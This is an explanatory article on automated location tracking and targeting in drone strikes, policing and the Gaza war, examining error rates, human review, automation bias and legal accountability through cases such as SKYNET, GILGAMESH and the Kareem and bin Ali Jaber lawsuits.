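# Automated location tracking and targeting: human oversight and accountability

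## How people are located automatically and how a location leads to force

Automated location tracking uses software to work out where a person is or has been from data that networks and cameras record about phones, vehicles and faces. Armies use it to decide whom and where to strike. Police forces use it to find suspects and stolen cars, and immigration agencies use it to find people they want to detain. The software is usually a decision-support system, which suggests or ranks people, places or actions and leaves the formal decision to a person. Much of the dispute over these systems concerns what that person checks, what they could have known, and who is accountable when the result is wrong.

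Automated tracking basically produces location fixes, which are estimates of where a device, vehicle or person is at a given time, with a margin of error. Almost every system locates a person indirectly, through an identifier. This is a number or feature that stands in for the person, such as a SIM card, the advertising ID that apps read from a phone, a number plate, or the numerical template that software makes from a face. Fixes collected over weeks form a pattern of life, a record of movements and contacts from which analysts infer who someone is or where they will be next.

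### Where a location fix comes from

A mobile network must identify the antenna serving a phone before it can connect a call, and the phone company keeps a record for billing. Most masts carry three antennas, each covering about 120 degrees, so a record places the phone within a wedge-shaped area beside the mast. The larger the area an antenna serves, the less precise the location, according to the American digital-rights group CDT. The Scientific Working Group on Digital Evidence (SWGDE), which writes guidance for forensic examiners, warns in *Recommendations for Historical Cell Site Analysis* (2025) that these records cannot pinpoint an address or establish who was using the phone. The recorded times can also be misread, because companies log calls in different time zones and sometimes mix several in one file.

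Phone companies can narrow the wedge to an arc by timing a signal's trip to the phone and back. They can also "ping" a phone for the police, which gives a live latitude and longitude with a radius of uncertainty. SWGDE says analysts must draw the radius on the map, because the central point alone is not a valid result. Companies do not keep pings as business records, so if the police fail to save one, nobody can check it later.

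A cell-site simulator, often called a Stingray or IMSI catcher, imitates a phone mast. Phones connect to the strongest nearby signal, so the simulator overpowers the real masts, as the Electronic Frontier Foundation describes in *Cell-Site Simulators/IMSI Catchers*. Every phone that connects, including those of bystanders, sends its identifying number, and the operator picks out the one sought. The US Department of Justice wrote in its 2015 policy that the devices give only signal strength and general direction and do not work as GPS locators. The ACLU (2015), a civil liberties organisation, replied the same day that they track phones very precisely, even inside homes. Both descriptions can be accurate, because one reading gives a rough bearing, while an operator who moves around and takes many readings can narrow the location to a building.

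Satellite positioning is more exact. The phone calculates its own coordinates from satellite signals, and apps can pass those coordinates to advertisers and data sellers along with the advertising ID. According to the US government's page *GPS Accuracy*, smartphones are typically accurate to within 4.9 metres under open sky and less accurate near buildings, bridges and trees. Zhong, Wray and colleagues (2026), in *A comparative analysis of positioning errors in 4G and 5G smartphones*, measured the error in ordinary use by having 27 research assistants carry phones and standalone GPS loggers on 160 trips around a Canadian campus. On foot, the phones' median error was about 2 to 5 metres above ground and 5.5 to 10.5 metres underground, with occasional errors far larger.

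Another of their results matters more for a raid or a strike. Of the points that phones recorded inside a building, 15 per cent (5G) to 21 per cent (4G) appeared outside it on the map. The accuracy circle that an Android phone supplies with its position does not rule out such errors, because the phone has only a 68 per cent chance of being inside the circle. Even a correct position can lead to the wrong door if the map or the address database is wrong.

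Number-plate readers have the opposite weakness. Police know where the camera stands, so the location is seldom in doubt, but errors arise in reading the plate and in the "hot list" of wanted plates that the software checks it against. The Roseville Police Department in California counted 1,427 alerts for stolen or felony vehicles and found that 1,011 of them, or 71 per cent, were misreads. TechSpot reported that Flock, which supplies the cameras, blamed the city's decision to photograph cars only from behind. But some false alerts come from a deliberate setting. *On Flock License Plate Tracking Cameras* (Schneier, 2026) reproduces an explanation that the system flagged a plate reading "34 10 DTM" when the hot list held "34 DTM" because police often start with a partial plate and want an alert if any of the listed characters match. The officer then has to notice the difference.

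With face recognition, too, the location is known from the camera, but the person's identity is uncertain. The software compares a template of the face with stored templates and returns those that score above a threshold. The error rate depends on the lighting, the angle, the threshold and the number of people on the list. A longer list can produce many more false matches. If the software wrongly matches one pair of strangers in 100,000, a search through a million faces will return about ten wrong people, whether or not the right person is on the list.

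Images from above show places and movement but seldom reveal identity. For the newest commercial satellites of the American company Maxar, *WorldView Legion* (2025), a data sheet from the defence company L3Harris, gives a pixel size of about 30 centimetres and a location error below 5 metres for 90% of points. The location error is plausible, since *Planet Geolocation Assessment* (Tan, Lin and Wolfe, 2022) measured 3.5 metres by the same standard in images from earlier WorldView satellites. At 30 centimetres, a car is about 15 pixels long and a person seen from overhead is one or two. Maxar's product page, *WorldView Legion*, advertises up to 15 passes a day, or one about every 48 minutes if they are spread over twelve hours of daylight. Drones can watch continuously and from much closer, though the coordinates that crews derive from the video become less accurate with distance and a slanting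 view.

| Source | Typical error | Typical delay |
|---|---|---|
| Cell-site records | From about 75 metres in cities to 5 kilometres in the country | Hours to weeks, because police ask afterwards; a ping is live |
| Cell-site simulator | No standard figure; shrinks as the operator takes more readings | Live |
| Satellite positioning and app data | 2 to 5 metres outdoors, more indoors or underground | Seconds from the phone; hours or longer through a data seller |
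| Number-plate reader | A few metres in place; misreads vary widely by site | Seconds, but the hot list may be out of date |
| Face recognition | A few metres in place; identity error varies with image, threshold and list | Seconds for a live camera; days for stored footage |
| Satellite image | Under 5 metres, nine times in ten | Most of an hour between looks at best, and longer at night |
| Drone video | Varies with distance and angle | Usually seconds |

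### Five claims behind an action

A fix by itself justifies nothing. Anyone who shoots, bombs or arrests on the strength of one relies on five claims:

1. The device is here.
2. This person has it.
3. This is the person sought.
4. Force or arrest against them is lawful.
5. All of this still holds at the moment of action.

Better positioning technology can show more precisely where a phone is, but not who is carrying it. Number plate tracking has the same limit, because it locates a car rather than its driver. In a study of the Israeli military's digital tools in Gaza, Human Rights Watch concluded that a phone is not a reliable proxy for a human target, because people in a war zone change numbers and devices, often suddenly. It also judged phone mast and GPS locations too inexact to be used alone for precision attacks. These limits matter in practice because the Israeli tool Where's Daddy?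 alerts operators when the phone of a person marked as a target enters a particular place, often the family home.

Suppose that a device's reported location is correct 90 per cent of the time, that its presumed user is carrying it 90 per cent of the time, and that this user is the person sought 80 per cent of the time. If the three are independent, the chance that all of them hold is 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.648, or about 65 per cent. About one action in three would therefore rest on a mistake. This calculation does not account for the age of the information or whether the action is lawful.

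Independence is a strong assumption, because one fault can make several claims false at once. In a household that shares phones, for example, analysts may have attached the wrong name to a number months ago, and the wrong person may also be carrying the phone today. With the same three figures, the chance that all the claims are true ranges from 60 per cent, if the errors never coincide, to 80 per cent, if they all fall in the same cases. Dependence changes the answer only moderately in this example, but it matters far more when people count confirmations. Two checks that are each wrong one time in ten will both be wrong one time in a hundred if they are independent. If both draw on the same SIM record, they will both be wrong one time in ten, and the second check will make people more confident without giving them new evidence.

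Information about a target becomes less reliable with time. A person on foot covers about 80 metres a minute, so a fix accurate to 5 metres is of little use to a pilot or an arrest team a few minutes later if the target is moving. The target's legal status can also change, for example when a fighter surrenders, a court withdraws a warrant or an owner gets a stolen car back.

### From a fix to a strike

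Military doctrine has a procedure for taking a target from first detection to attack. The American version, in the Joint Chiefs of Staff's *JP 3-60* (2018), has six steps for targets that turn up during operations: find, fix, track, target, engage and assess. NATO's targeting doctrine, *AJP-3.9*, includes a person or a group of people among possible targets, though the United States has entered a reservation because its own definition is narrower.

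Finding means detecting a possible target and deciding whether to pursue it, keep watching it, or drop it, possibly by entering it on a no-strike list. To fix it, staff point more sensors at it until they have a positive identification and a location accurate enough for the weapon. They then track it, and if they lose sight of it, they normally have to fix it again. In the "target" step, officers check the proposed attack against the commander's guidance, the law of war and the rules of engagement, choose a weapon, make a collateral damage estimate (a forecast of how many civilians the strike will kill or injure), and obtain approval. Engaging means passing the order and attacking, while crews keep checking the target's identity in case something has changed. Assessing means establishing whether the weapon hit and what it did. A confirmed miss may lead to a second attack.

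The written procedure assigns each of the five claims to a step. The fix step covers identity, the target step covers lawfulness, and tracking and the last check before release cover whether everything still holds. Time pressure makes this procedure harder to follow. For fleeting targets, the Joint Chiefs of Staff call for "a very compressed decision cycle", and they note that an aircraft with both sensors and weapons may carry out the first five steps alone, with much less coordination and approval.

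### From a fix to an arrest

An arrest follows similar steps under different names. At the Roseville Police Department, a hot-list alert shows where a car was seen. A dispatcher compares the photograph with the listed plate and calls the agency that listed it to check that the car is still wanted. Officers then search near the camera, read the plate themselves and repeat it to the dispatcher. They may stop the car only after the department has confirmed an active criminal violation. None of the 1,011 misreads led to a stop or an arrest.

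People in a wrongly stopped car can speak, show papers and go home, and a judge can release someone the police should not have arrested. People wrongly targeted in a strike have none of these chances, but a police stop can also involve the threat of deadly force. The Los Angeles Police Commission's Office of the Inspector General found in its *Review of the Department's ALPR System and Use in the Field* (2026) that hot-list alerts led to 68 stops with arrests in two months of 2025, and that officers used "high-risk" tactics in 46 of them. In a high-risk stop, officers call for backup, draw their weapons and order people out of the car. If the plate or the list is wrong, armed officers confront someone who has no idea why they are there.

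### The basic legal rules

The law of war sets three main limits on an attack. Distinction requires attackers to aim only at fighters, civilians taking a direct part in hostilities, and military objectives. If in doubt, they must presume a person is a civilian. Proportionality forbids an attack if the civilian harm the attacker expects is excessive in relation to the concrete and direct military advantage. Precautions in attack require the attacker to do everything feasible to verify the target and limit harm to civilians.

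Location data is relevant to all three, since armies also use it to estimate how many civilians are near a target. Human Rights Watch warned that an area full of civilians can look empty if people there have no electricity to charge their phones.

Police must meet a different test, which lawyers call individual suspicion. In the United States, an officer needs reasonable suspicion, based on specific facts, to stop someone briefly, and probable cause to make an arrest. In both cases, the facts must point to that person. The Department of Justice also requires its agents to obtain a warrant supported by probable cause before they use a cell-site simulator, except in emergencies and a few other narrow cases. Geofence warrants, which order a company to hand over data on every device in an area, raise a problem in *Chatrie v. United States* because they begin with a place and no suspect.

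The Roseville Police Department promises that an alert is never the sole ground for a stop and that officers act on "independent observations unrelated to the alert". Yet its procedure allows a stop once officers have read the plate and confirmed that it is still on the list. Those checks are worth making, but they confirm the alert rather than provide independent grounds for the stop.

### Approval and verification

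Human review means that a person checks a system's output before anyone acts on it. The term covers two quite different activities, approval and verification. A reviewer approves the output by looking at it and agreeing to it, as when a supervisor reads a target file and signs it. To verify it, the reviewer checks it against evidence from outside the system's output, as when an officer calls the owner of a supposedly stolen car.

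Officers who review a license plate alert can confirm that the camera read the plate correctly without establishing that the car is stolen. In the two months that the Inspector General examined, Los Angeles officers confirmed 161 alerts as accurate plate matches for cars that further investigation showed were not stolen. The errors were in the hot lists, where plates can remain after the owner has recovered the car. Over the same period, alerts led to the recovery of 337 stolen vehicles, so there was roughly one false lead for every two recoveries. The Inspector General cautions that the data are incomplete. The figure of 161 also counts alerts, so it does not support the claim in some press accounts that police pulled over 161 innocent people.

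The same problem exists with phone records. The Scientific Working Group on Digital Evidence (SWGDE) recommends that examiners map a sample by hand or run the data through a second program that works differently. Either check will catch a mapping mistake, but neither can show that someone else had the phone.

Reviewers need time to verify a system's output, and they have little when a military target is available only briefly. They also need independent evidence, such as data from a different sensor, a witness's account, or a call to the agency that made the entry. Without it, they can only reread the same output.

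Agencies most easily misjudge the need to know the error rate, because even a low rate can produce mostly false alerts. Suppose that 100,000 cars pass a camera, ten of them are wanted, and the software wrongly matches one innocent plate in 4,000. It will raise about 25 false alerts and ten true ones. The software is wrong about only 0.025 per cent of the innocent cars, but about 71 per cent of its alerts are false, and the officer needs to know the second figure. People who don't know it tend to trust the machine. Psychologists call this automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's suggestion without looking for contrary evidence or despite having it. Experiments have tested how strongly it affects reviewers.

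Finally, a reviewer needs the power to refuse. Reviewers have little of that power if they must explain rejections but not acceptances, or if they have a quota of targets to fill. Written rules can also require less than verification. Los Angeles policy requires officers only to "attempt to verify" a record before a stop, and TechSpot notes that California law does not require officers to verify each alert.

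### Forms of accountability

When an action turns out to be wrong, an employer can discipline the people involved, a prosecutor can put them on trial, and the person harmed can sue for compensation. A regulator or inspector can examine the whole system. Under international law, a state is responsible for unlawful acts by its armed forces and owes reparation, whether or not a court convicts any individual. An agency can also publicly explain what happened and how often, as Roseville did with its misreads.

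Discipline and criminal charges work best against deliberate abuse. The Institute for Justice (2026), an American public-interest law firm, lists an officer in Columbus, Ohio, whom the police suspended over hundreds of searches for a single plate, and a Florida deputy whom police arrested for allegedly searching 300 times for a woman he wanted to date. Reporters had noticed odd patterns in the Florida department's audit data. It is harder to hold anyone responsible for an honest mistake, because the person who enters a plate, the agency that shares the entry and the officer who makes the stop may never meet. The institute also describes a Colorado driver whom police stopped repeatedly because officers had mistakenly put his plate on a hot list.

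Los Angeles police similarly attributed errors like those involving the 161 cars mainly to delays "outside of the Department's control", such as another police force or an owner failing to clear a plate, 404 Media reported in *LAPD Regularly Pulled Over Innocent People*. The inspection still led the Inspector General to recommend a halt to new cameras and contracts, and the department let its contract with Flock expire.

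People who are tracked may be unable to enforce an agency's internal rules. The Department of Justice states that its policy on cell-site simulators creates no right that anyone can assert in court, so a breach may lead to a reprimand for the agent without giving the person tracked a claim under the policy.

Every form of accountability also depends on records. The Los Angeles software entered "no action taken" whenever an officer selected nothing, and 4,575 alerts received that label. The Inspector General could not tell from those entries whether an officer had weighed an alert and declined to act or had been busy with another call.

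## American drone strikes guided by phone data

Since 2002 the United States has used drones to kill suspected members of al-Qaeda and allied groups in countries such as Yemen, Somalia and Pakistan. The Central Intelligence Agency (CIA) carried out some of these strikes, and the military's Joint Special Operations Command (JSOC) others. Crews often used a phone's location to find the person they wanted. Much of the public evidence comes from secret documents, many of them leaked by Edward Snowden, a former contractor for the National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts communications for the US government. A few former operators have also given accounts.

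### Locating and striking a handset

In February 2014, The Intercept reported that the NSA located a suspect's SIM card or handset, and that the CIA or the military then launched a drone strike or night raid against whoever was holding it. The article, Glenn Greenwald and Jeremy Scahill's *The NSA's Secret Role in the U.S. Assassination Program*, drew on Snowden's documents and on an anonymous former drone operator from a JSOC task force that hunted "high value" targets. Brandon Bryant, a former Air Force sensor operator, supported the account.

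JSOC's locating system was code-named GILGAMESH. According to Schneier's *Everything We Know About How the NSA Tracks People's Physical Location*, a device attached to the drone searched for the phone as the drone circled. It worked much like the cell-site simulators that police use, except that the aircraft could take readings from every side without anyone on the ground. The method failed if the target switched the phone off.

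Tracking a phone could also lead to the wrong person. The former operator said that some people, unaware that their phones were being tracked, lent them to friends, spouses and children. A strike on a lent phone might hit the owner's child. Some Taliban leaders knew about the tracking and used it to mislead the NSA. At meetings they put all their SIM cards in a bag, mixed them up and each took one when they left. If ten people do this at random, each card has a one in ten chance of being with its owner, however precisely the NSA can locate it, though a strike might still hit a fighter.

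The operator also said that Geo Cell, the NSA unit that ran the tracking, sometimes helped with strikes without knowing whether the person carrying the phone was the intended target. "We're not going after people – we're going after their phones," he said, as quoted in emptywheel's *Death by Geolocation* (2014). He is one anonymous source and gave no count of the mistakes. But Michael Flynn, who headed the Defense Intelligence Agency from 2012 to 2014, told The Intercept on the record, for *Firing Blind*, that other sources had to confirm the person's presence "because what you really intercepted was the phone".

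*Firing Blind* reports on a secret Pentagon study of JSOC's operations in Yemen and Somalia in 2011 and 2012. Intercepted signals supplied more than half of the intelligence on targets, much of it from foreign governments. The military received 8,900 reports of cell phone data a month in Afghanistan, but only 50 in Yemen and 160 in Somalia. Most targets in Yemen were about 500 kilometres from the American base in Djibouti, so drones could spend half their flight time getting there and back.

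Analysts tried to verify who had the phone. Once they had located it, they studied live video for physical characteristics that matched the target. A British document on strikes in Afghanistan mentions clothing and gait. Because video doesn't depend on the phone signal, it can reveal that a SIM was lent or swapped, if the analysts know what the target looks like and can see him well enough. Only some of the Reaper drones in Yemen and Somalia had high-definition cameras. Crews also had too few aircraft to watch everyone continuously, which left gaps in coverage, called "blinks" in the study. After a blink, analysts might have to rely on the phone alone to judge whether they were watching the same man as before.

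Mistakes were also hard to discover afterwards. Drones hovered over the site to see whether the missile had hit and whether the phone had gone dead, but a dead phone did not show who had been carrying it. There was usually nobody on the ground to examine the body or collect papers. Techdirt's *Latest Snowden Leak Shows NSA's Involvement In US Drone-Based Assassination Program* (2013) recounts that the NSA recorded one attack as aimed at someone "believed to be" Hassan Ghul, an al-Qaeda operative, and that intercepts confirmed only later that he was dead. The identification was correct in that case, but no published record shows how often such identifications were wrong.

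### SKYNET and the search for couriers

Tracking a SIM card requires a suspect to start with. The NSA also tried to find new suspects by looking for phones that behaved like those of known couriers for al-Qaeda's senior leaders. The NSA's *SKYNET* (June 2012), a slide presentation that The Intercept published in 2015, explains the experiment.

The data were phone metadata, which are records of calls and locations but not of what was said. The analysts took about 55 million "selectors", or phone identifiers, that had appeared in Pakistan and nowhere else except Afghanistan. For each one, they calculated 80 features of its use and travel, such as the average number of incoming calls a day. The couriers' phones connected to more masts than a typical phone, because couriers travel more.

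The NSA had only seven known courier phones, each a pairing of a phone number with the subscriber number on a SIM card. The analysts hid one of the seven, trained the software on the other six and on 100,000 phones picked at random, and tested whether it could find the hidden one. They repeated this for each courier phone. Their first method averaged the couriers' features and ranked other phones by how close they came to that average. To catch half of the couriers, it had to flag at least 20 per cent of ordinary phones. They also tried a random forest, a classifier made of many decision trees, each of which sorts phones by a series of tests on their features and then votes. It caught half of the couriers while wrongly flagging only 0.18 per cent of the random phones.

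To get more training examples, the analysts then searched NSA reports for the word "courier" and kept the mobile numbers that had "interesting" travel patterns. With these phones added, the false positive rate fell to 0.008 per cent, while the software again missed half of the couriers. The improvement is harder to interpret because the analysts chose the examples partly for the behaviour they wanted the software to detect. The hidden couriers also came slightly lower in the ranking than before.

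Both error rates sound tiny, but the software was searching an entire country:

- 55,000,000 × 0.00008 = 4,400 phones wrongly marked at the lower rate.
- 55,000,000 × 0.0018 = 99,000 phones wrongly marked at the higher rate.

The number of innocent people would be somewhat smaller, because some people use more than one SIM card. If 1,000 of the phones belonged to couriers, which is a generous assumption, the software would find 500 of them. Couriers' phones would then make up about 10 per cent of the phones it marked at the lower rate, and about 0.5 per cent at the higher rate. If there were only 100 courier phones, their share at the lower rate would be about 1 per cent.

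These figures are also uncertain because they rest on very few phones. An error rate of 0.008 per cent in a test on 100,000 phones is eight phones, and half of seven couriers is three or four. Patrick Ball, a data scientist quoted by ZME Science, said the NSA's assessment was "ridiculously optimistic" if it tested the software on the same records it had used for training. According to the slides, the analysts did hide each courier phone from the software before testing, which partly meets his objection. The slides do not make clear whether the random phones were also new to the software. If they were not, the true number of false positives could be well above 4,400.

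On the other hand, nothing in the slides suggests that the NSA treated every phone above the threshold as a courier's. The analysts looked at the 500 highest-scoring phones and found that the agency had already "tasked" 21 of them, or singled them out for surveillance. A random 500 would be expected to include fewer than one, so the classifier had evidently picked up a real pattern. But that expected number implies that the NSA was already tasking roughly 70,000 phones in this population, surely far more than belonged to al-Qaeda couriers, so the tasking of a phone is weak evidence that its user was a courier.

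One of the phones near the top probably belonged to Ahmad Muaffaq Zaidan, an Al Jazeera journalist who had interviewed Osama bin Laden before the September 2001 attacks. The phone scored highest among those that had travelled to both Peshawar and Lahore. The slide labels him as both a member of al-Qaeda and an employee of Al Jazeera. Zaidan denies any link with al-Qaeda. A reporter who travels to meet militants may well leave phone records like those of a courier, and the software could tell the two apart only if their habits differed.

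The presentation does not mention any strikes or say what analysts should do with a high score, and it calls the results preliminary. The Ars Technica article *The NSA's SKYNET program may be killing thousands of innocent people* therefore claims far more than the slides support. Popular Science's *Can The NSA's Machines Recognize A Terrorist?* points out that nobody outside the agency knew how it used the data, and reports that American drones had killed 3,994 people in Pakistan since 2004. That is fewer than the 4,400 false positives at the lower rate, so the government cannot have been killing everyone the software marked. Scores might still have led analysts to put a person under surveillance that ended in a strike, but there is no public evidence either way. Israeli officers, by contrast, have described how they used scores from Lavender, a comparable system, in Gaza.

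### Who approved a strike

The formal decision on JSOC's strikes in Yemen and Somalia involved many people. The Intercept's *The Kill Chain* describes a May 2013 slide that sets out two stages. In the first, a JSOC task force and other agencies built the case against a person and condensed it into a "baseball card". The file went to the regional military command, the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the secretary of defence, senior officials of the National Security Council and finally President Barack Obama, who approved each target but, according to the slide, not each strike.

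JSOC then had 60 days to act. It needed consent for the strike from the regional command, the American ambassador and the CIA's station chief in the country. The country's own government was also supposed to agree, and a single refusal could stop the operation. If the 60 days ran out, analysts had to rebuild the case from the start. A former special operations officer said this could create pressure to strike before the deadline.

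The White House published its standards in the same month. A target had to pose a "continuing, imminent threat" to Americans and be impossible to capture. The standards also required "near certainty" that the target was present and that the strike would not injure or kill civilians. The Pentagon study describes looser rules, which required a threat to American interests or personnel and a low collateral damage estimate, and applied "near certainty" only to the target's presence. That certainty had to rest on two forms of intelligence, with nothing to contradict them. A spokesperson for the National Security Council would not explain the differences but said the published guidelines remained in effect.

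The second form of intelligence helps only if it is independent of the first, and video of an unidentified man in the house where the phone is adds very little to the phone signal. The 60-day approval came too early to establish who would be carrying the phone. Officials in Washington could judge who the wanted person was and whether killing him was lawful, but only the people watching on the day could check who had the phone.

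Defenders of the programme stressed how many people were involved. Mark McCurley, a former drone pilot who worked on operations in Yemen, described "a lot of lawyers and a lot of review" for important targets, and said that people monitored every strike from start to finish. Obama said in 2012 that he was ultimately responsible for the process. These accounts are a fair reply to the claim that software chose the targets and fired the missiles, but they don't address the Pentagon study's complaint that accurate identification remained a "critical" problem because of limited technology and a shortage of aircraft.

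Some strikes targeted unknown people whose behaviour looked suspicious. In 2012 officials said that Obama had approved such attacks in Yemen, under rules that they called tighter than the CIA's in Pakistan. JSOC had only 16 authorised targets in Yemen at the end of June 2012, but the Bureau of Investigative Journalism counted at least 293 people killed there in 2011 and 2012, 55 of them civilians. Attacks on unknown people may help explain the difference. The CIA, which reportedly had its own target list, was also responsible for some of the deaths.

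In January 2015 a CIA strike in Pakistan killed an American and an Italian whom al-Qaeda was holding hostage. The White House said that, after "near continuous surveillance", there had been "near certainty" that the hostages were not there. Officials may have been sincere. Near certainty describes how confident the decision-makers are, and they have no reason to be less confident when captors keep hostages out of sight.

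### Zaidan, Kareem and the American courts

Zaidan learned from the published slides that the NSA had marked him as a suspected terrorist. In March 2017 he sued the US government together with Bilal Abdul Kareem, an American journalist who reported from rebel-held Syria. Both believed they were on the government's list of approved targets, informally called the "Kill List", and wanted a chance to contest their inclusion.

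Zaidan lost first, in 2018, when the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia ruled in *Zaidan v. Trump* that he lacked standing. To have standing in federal court, a person must show an actual or imminent injury that the defendant caused and that the court can remedy. The judge let Zaidan rely on the leaked slides, over the government's objection, and accepted that his name was on them. But Zaidan had not connected SKYNET to the Kill List, a link missing from the slides, and he did not allege that the United States had ever attacked anyone whom SKYNET had identified.

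Kareem had more to support his case. In the summer of 2016 he had narrowly escaped five explosions in three months. Two hit his news organisation's office, one hit a place where he had been preparing an interview, one destroyed a vehicle his team used, and one went off metres from his car. The judge found it plausible that the United States was trying to kill him. She dismissed his three statutory claims as political questions, which courts leave to the president and Congress, but allowed his three constitutional claims to continue.

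Kareem then asked the government whether it had targeted him, on what basis, and whether it was behind the five explosions. The government invoked the state secrets privilege, which lets it withhold evidence whose disclosure would endanger national security. After reading classified statements, the judge agreed that the case could not continue without risking disclosure. She dismissed it in 2019 in *Kareem v. Haspel* (U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia), although she opened her opinion by asking what constitutional right could be more essential than due process before the government takes a life.

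The appeal court also ruled against Kareem, but because he lacked standing. Henderson (2021), in *Kareem v. Haspel*, wrote for three judges that Kareem had not plausibly alleged that any of the strikes was American or that any was aimed at him. His lawyer conceded that nobody could be certain that the missile in the third attack was a Hellfire, the type he associated with American drones. Syrian and Russian forces were bombing the same region, and the Syrian government was known to target journalists. The court threw out the lower court's ruling on state secrets without deciding whether it was correct, and ordered that court to dismiss the case.

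| Claim | How it ended |
|---|---|
| All of Zaidan's claims | No standing (2018); he did not appeal |
| Both men's claims against the president personally | The statute they sued under does not cover the president (2018) |
| Kareem: his listing was arbitrary, unlawful and beyond the agencies' powers | Political question (2018); the appeal court did not review that ground and ordered dismissal for lack of standing (2021) |
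| Kareem: his listing violated due process, free speech and the protection against unlawful seizure and killing | State secrets (2019); the appeal court replaced this with lack of standing (2021) |

In November 2021 the Supreme Court declined to hear Kareem's case and gave no reason, according to *Stop Unlawful Drone Strikes In the news*, a page from the legal charity Reprieve.

Henderson reasonably worried that if five explosions in a war zone were enough for standing, almost anyone there who owned a phone and had met militants could sue. But the rule she applied requires facts that a target can hardly obtain, because a person under attack cannot tell who fired a missile and the agencies that know can refuse to say. The ruling on standing also leaves open whether the government may invoke the state secrets privilege to end a citizen's claim that it plans to kill him.

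Courts can decline to rule on whether a strike was lawful even when the victims' family does not have to prove who fired the missile. A strike in the Yemeni village of Khashamer in 2012 killed Salem and Waleed bin Ali Jaber. Reprieve (2022) cites a leaked cable showing that American officials realised within hours that both were innocent. Their relative Faisal sued for an apology. The courts dismissed the case in 2017 because, according to the legal scholar Cohn, they treated the strike's legality as a political question reserved to the executive.

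### Allies that provide bases or data

The bin Ali Jaber family also sued Germany because they wanted its government to stop the use of Ramstein, an American air base in south-western Germany, for unlawful strikes. Signals between American pilots and drones over Yemen pass through a satellite relay station at the base. The pilots needed the station because the curvature of the earth prevented them from controlling the drones directly from the United States, according to GPIL's *Federal Administrative Court rules that the United States may continue to use* (2021).

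A court in Cologne dismissed the claim in 2015. An appeal court in Münster ruled in 2019 that Germany had a duty to protect people such strikes might endanger, but the Federal Administrative Court overturned that decision in 2020. The federal court held that the government had done enough through diplomacy, as explained in *No responsibility, no consequences* by ECCHR, the Berlin human rights organisation that supported the family.

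On 15 July 2025 the Federal Constitutional Court rejected the family's complaint, but it set out when a state could be liable in such a case. Germany has a general duty to uphold fundamental human rights and the core rules of the law of war, even where the events take place abroad. That can become a concrete duty to protect particular people from another state, and they need not be German or live in Germany, according to the court's headnotes, which Becker and Augustin (2025), in *Rechtsprechungsübersicht im Öffentlichen Recht*, summarise. Two conditions apply:

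- German state bodies must have made a specific contribution of some weight, a requirement that Alpmann Schmidt (2025), a legal publisher, reproduces in full.
- There must be a serious danger that the other state will systematically violate rules that protect life.

The court said the complaint was unfounded under these standards, according to Al-Monitor's *German court rejects Yemenis claim over US strikes* (2025). The second condition is especially hard to meet because a family must show evidence of a systematic practice in a mostly secret programme, and proving that one strike killed innocent relatives is not enough. Frau and Brunner note in a 2026 commentary that the court also gives weight to the German government's own reading of international law. ECCHR said the judgment had failed to send a strong signal, though it later told supporters that the court had upheld an important principle.

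Passing on phone data is arguably a more specific contribution than tolerating a relay station, since the data can help select whom the missile hits. Two Somali nomads tried to bring a claim on this basis in the Netherlands. In January 2014 an American strike on a convoy of the armed group al-Shabaab missed its leader, Ahmed Godane, but killed the two young daughters of one of the men and destroyed their livestock. Their lawyers at Prakken d'Oliveira argued that the Dutch state shared responsibility because it had given the Americans essential information for their drone programme in Somalia.

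One of the lawyers, Göran Sluiter, expected a better chance of compensation in the Netherlands than in the United States, where he thought the government would plead national security. He also argued that the Americans should have realised from the many cattle in the area that people were nearby. DutchNews' *Somali tribesmen to sue Dutch state over US drone strike* (2015) reported that the Dutch defence ministry confirmed it exchanged information with the United States in Somalia but said it did not know how other countries used what it supplied.

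No judge reviewed that answer, because the nomads did not take the case to court, according to the Nuhanovic Foundation's *Somali Drone Victims vs the State of the Netherlands*. They could not afford a lawsuit, and the authorities had granted them legal aid only on a second attempt.

A separate Dutch lawsuit, by a coalition of citizens, challenged the exchange of data with the NSA more generally. While it was under way, the government had to correct its statements to parliament about 1.8 million call records. The Dutch secret service had gathered the records from satellite traffic, some of it from Afghanistan, and passed them to the NSA, according to Blom (2014), in *Dutch lawyers and journalists (and ISOC NL) sue government over NSA links*. Ministers had previously implied that the Americans collected them.

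## Gaza: lists of people, tracking to homes and approval of strikes

After Hamas-led armed groups attacked southern Israel on 7 October 2023, the Israeli army used several systems to find buildings and people as it bombed the Gaza Strip. As in Yemen, a phone often served as a proxy for a person. One Israeli system reportedly marked as many as 37,000 people, compared with JSOC's 16 authorised targets in Yemen in mid-2012.

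The most detailed allegations come from Israeli intelligence officers who spoke anonymously to the journalist Yuval Abraham. He published six officers' accounts in *‘Lavender’* (Abraham, 2024) for +972 Magazine and its Hebrew partner Local Call. The army acknowledges the main tools but disputes the accounts of how its officers used them. Human Rights Watch compared the press reports with the military's publications and could not establish when or where the army had used each tool, so it is seldom possible to match the officers' accounts to a particular strike.

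### Monitoring the evacuation by phone

On 13 October 2023 the army ordered everyone in northern Gaza, more than a million people, to move south within 24 hours. It followed their movements with a system that tracked over a million mobile phones, mainly by estimating each phone's position from the masts it could reach. At the army's southern headquarters in Beersheba, reporters saw large screens showing a live map of Gaza divided into 620 blocks, each coloured by how many residents had left. Officers told them that the army used the map to help decide what it could do in a block and which weapons to use.

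Before the war, Gaza had 1,041,198 active mobile subscriptions, according to Human Rights Watch. That is about one for every two residents, so the army had to infer where people without one were, including most children. An average block held about 3,500 people. If a block was correctly rated "90 per cent evacuated", about 350 people would still be there, and the rating would not show which buildings they were in. Flat batteries and damaged masts would make a block look emptier than it was.

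In May 2024 Human Rights Watch found what appears to be data from this system in the source code of the army's public evacuation website. For each block, the data included population figures consistent with a ten-year-old census, the movement of civilians, the number of attacks so far and the surnames of the largest families. The data matched the army's positions in mid-November 2023. The army apparently also used such data to forecast how many civilians an attack would harm. If so, a mistake on the map could affect whether a strike was approved.

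### Lists of buildings and lists of people

In earlier wars the Israeli air force ran out of targets after a few weeks. The government announced a "targeting directorate" in 2019 to produce more, according to RUSI, a British defence think tank. One of the army's tools for this is the Gospel (*Habsora* in Hebrew), which processes surveillance data and recommends buildings and other structures to attack. According to media reports, these are military sites, tunnels, the family homes of suspected militants, and "power targets", which are civilian buildings. Intelligence analysts told reporters that the army hit power targets to shock people into putting pressure on Hamas.

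An intelligence official told the Washington Post, in an article republished by the NZ Herald, that the army requires an officer to sign off on each recommendation. Aviv Kochavi, a former head of the army, said in 2023 that analysts used to produce 50 targets a year in Gaza, while the new system had produced 100 in a day, half of which the army attacked. Officers may have rejected many of the others, or they may not have had the time or aircraft to attack them.

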